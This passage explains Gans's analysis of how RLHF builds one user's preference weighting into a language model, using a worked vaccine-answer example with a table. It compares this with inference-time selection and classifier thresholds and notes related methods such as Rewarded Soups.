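Gârbacea recommends combining prompts for what the user needs now with training for stable, long-term preferences. One reason is that prompts supposedly change a model's surface behavior more easily than its reasoning, though the paper gives no measurements to support this. The break-even is a firmer reason, because when a preference lasts, the savings at inference have more time to offset the training.

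### Building one weighting into a model

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyzes the timing of these choices and describes RLHF as moving work from inference to training. The developer trains the policy to produce the preferred kind of answer directly, instead of generating many answers and selecting one each time. This is useful when selection takes too long or the budget allows only a few samples, but it commits the policy to the weights used in training.

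For example, suppose the original policy is equally likely to answer "How do vaccines work?" with the father's simple page or the doctor's short abstract. The page scores 1 for simplicity and 0 for brevity, and the abstract scores 0 and 1. The father gives simplicity a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2, so the page is worth 0.8 to him and the abstract 0.2. The doctor's weights are the reverse. If RLHF trains the policy with the father's weights, the results are:

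| Policy | Probability of the simple page | Average value to the father | Average value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ | 77% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.8% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Perfect selection for each user | depends on the user | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Selecting among samples later can't easily reverse this loss, because ten samples from the policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would include an abstract only about 2 percent of the time.

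Gans proves a general version of this result. If two weightings have different best answers, a policy trained on one does worse under the other than a system that sees the user's weights and picks the best answer. The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a small penalty for leaving the reference policy. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy gives only the best answer for its training weights, regardless of the user's weights.

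The comparison favors selection because it assumes that selection always finds the best answer. Such a system would beat the trained policy even under the training weights, because the policy sometimes writes something else. A real system has an imperfect scorer and a limited number of candidates, which may not include the best answer. If the scorer is noisy or there are only two or three samples, the trained policy could be the better choice even for a user whose weights differ somewhat from the training weights.

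RLHF does no such harm when people want the same thing. Gans also proves that it improves results when the objective is stable and the reward model measures it correctly. The doctor and the father both want correct facts about vaccines, so training the policy for accuracy helps them both. They disagree about length, which is better chosen at request time. When developers must train a disputed weighting into the policy, Gans recommends a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which also limits the damage from errors in the reward model.

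A similar argument applies to models that judge answers. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that an answer is acceptable. If showing a bad answer is four times as harmful as withholding a good one, the system should show only answers with a probability above 80 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold should be 50 percent. One accurate classifier can be used with both thresholds, whereas training it to give one kind of error more weight may make it worse at distinguishing answers near the other threshold. Gans proves this under assumptions about how training responds to its objective, and notes that some common ways of weighting errors don't satisfy them.

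The argument against fixed weights favors inference-time methods only over training methods that fix the weights in advance. Rewarded Soups and MAESTRO also apply each user's weights after training, so they can give the doctor and the father different answers without a guide model.
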